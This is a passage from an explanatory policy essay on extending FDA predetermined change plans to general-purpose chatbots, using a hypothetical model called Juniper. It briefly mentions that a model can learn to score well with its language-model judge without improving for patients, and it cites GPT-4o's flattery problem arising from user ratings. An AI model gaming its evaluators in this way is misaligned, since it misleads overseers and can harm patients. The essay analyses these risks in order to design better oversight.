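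Only 45.8% of the 2024 public summaries gave any information on patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and 15.5% covered race or ethnicity. Without this information, a reader cannot check whether the manufacturer tested the device on people like them. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports gaps in summaries of devices cleared since 2021. Its researchers searched the documents for words such as "bias", "robustness" and "traceability" and then reviewed the passages by hand, so they may have missed summaries that covered a subject in other words.

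Both studies covered device summaries in general, so they don't show how well manufacturers describe the plans. Still, a manufacturer that omits who was in its original test may not disclose much more about future tests.

### From a device to a chatbot

Most AI devices that the FDA has authorised do not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. The agency cleared one that does, UpDoc, in December 2025, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), although *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that it had not authorised any. The latter paper considers it an open question whether the FDA's system can handle such models. UpDoc is weak evidence that the method would suit an open-ended chatbot, because it has a narrow job under a clinician's supervision and a fixed protocol underlies its conversation with the patient.

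Approving changes in advance is difficult for a general-purpose model for three main reasons. The model has no single intended use that its changes could be required to stay within. Many of its answers have no agreed right or wrong, whereas a prediction that a patient will become unstable can be checked against what happened. Further training may also give the model abilities that nobody planned.

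The last difficulty is the most serious. In the patient-monitor example, the manufacturer needs a new submission because it wants to advertise predictions. But a chatbot's users can use abilities that its developer hasn't advertised. If an update made Juniper better at hacking, criminals could use that ability whether or not the developer knew about it.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes no change in policy. As Innolitics describes it, the manufacturer would have to test the finished product as configured for use, not just the underlying model. The tests could cover ten areas, such as recognising emergencies, keeping to the product's intended task when users try to manipulate it, and indicating uncertainty. After a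 change, the manufacturer could repeat the tests, possibly under a predetermined plan.

This restores much of what the method needs, because a product for adjusting insulin doses has a defined use even if the model inside it does not. But the manufacturer may not control that model. If a company built such a product on Juniper, Juniper's developer could change the model overnight. The FDA asks whether contracts or technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to these updates. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including commitments to give notice of updates, and let manufacturers cite it. Developers could then inform the FDA without revealing their secrets to every customer, though the FDA recognises that they have "limited incentive to disclose".

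Grading open-ended answers is harder. Manufacturers may use another language model to judge them, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The paper proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge has helped to select. That seems sensible, because a model can learn to score well with its judge without becoming better for patients. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o when it relied on users' ratings in both training and testing.

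The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch measures only one version, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The argument is persuasive for frequent mistakes that a company can quickly reverse, but much weaker for a model that might help someone make a weapon, because monitoring could detect the failure only after the harm.

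### Which changes to Juniper could qualify

A regulator could still approve many routine changes to a chatbot in advance, especially changes to the parts around the model.

| Change | Suitable for a plan? | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the chemistry filter | Yes | It stops at least 190 of 200 unseen dangerous requests and blocks no more harmless ones than before |
| Compressing the weights or upgrading the serving software | Yes | Scores on a fixed set of tests stay within a small margin |
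| Sending some requests to a smaller model | Yes, if the plan names the model | The combined service passes the same tests |
| Editing the system prompt | Partly | Staff may change the tone but not the instruction to refer medical questions to a doctor |
| Fine-tuning for style | Partly | Tests for flattery, dangerous abilities and refusals show no material change |
| Adding a tool | Only a specific tool with fixed permissions | It can read approved websites but cannot send messages or make purchases |
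| Replacing the main model, or training it for major new abilities | No | A new full evaluation |

Thursday's filter would have failed under this plan, because it stopped only 182 of the 200 requests. The plan would have had to cover Friday's smaller model before that model answered anyone.

For fine-tuning, the plan should also include tests of abilities that the developer does not mean to change. If Juniper's hacking score rose by more than a set amount, the update would fall outside the plan and need a new review, even if the developer did not intend to advertise the improvement. This would correct the weakness in the patient-monitor rule, at least for dangers that somebody had thought to test for. It would not reveal an unexpected ability, so the plan should expire after a fixed period or when outsiders find a new kind of risk.

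Developers could also game a pass mark by trying repeatedly. A filter that really stops only 93% of dangerous requests has about a 17% chance of stopping 190 or more in a random sample of 200. If the developer made five such filters and tested each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − (1 − 0.166)⁵ ≈ 60%

The regulator should therefore see the failed attempts as well as the successful one. For the most dangerous subjects, it would be safer for the regulator or an independent tester to hold the questions and run the test.

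Device manufacturers have a strong reason to accept these conditions, because a plan spares them repeated submissions. Developers of general-purpose models generally don't need approval to release an update, so a plan would save them little. The EU comes closest to offering a similar bargain, because signatories of its code must reassess a model before making a change that materially undermines their safety case. The AI Office could agree in advance that filter updates that pass specified tests don't count as such changes. Developers could then repair filters quickly, and the office's small staff could review one set of tests instead of every update.
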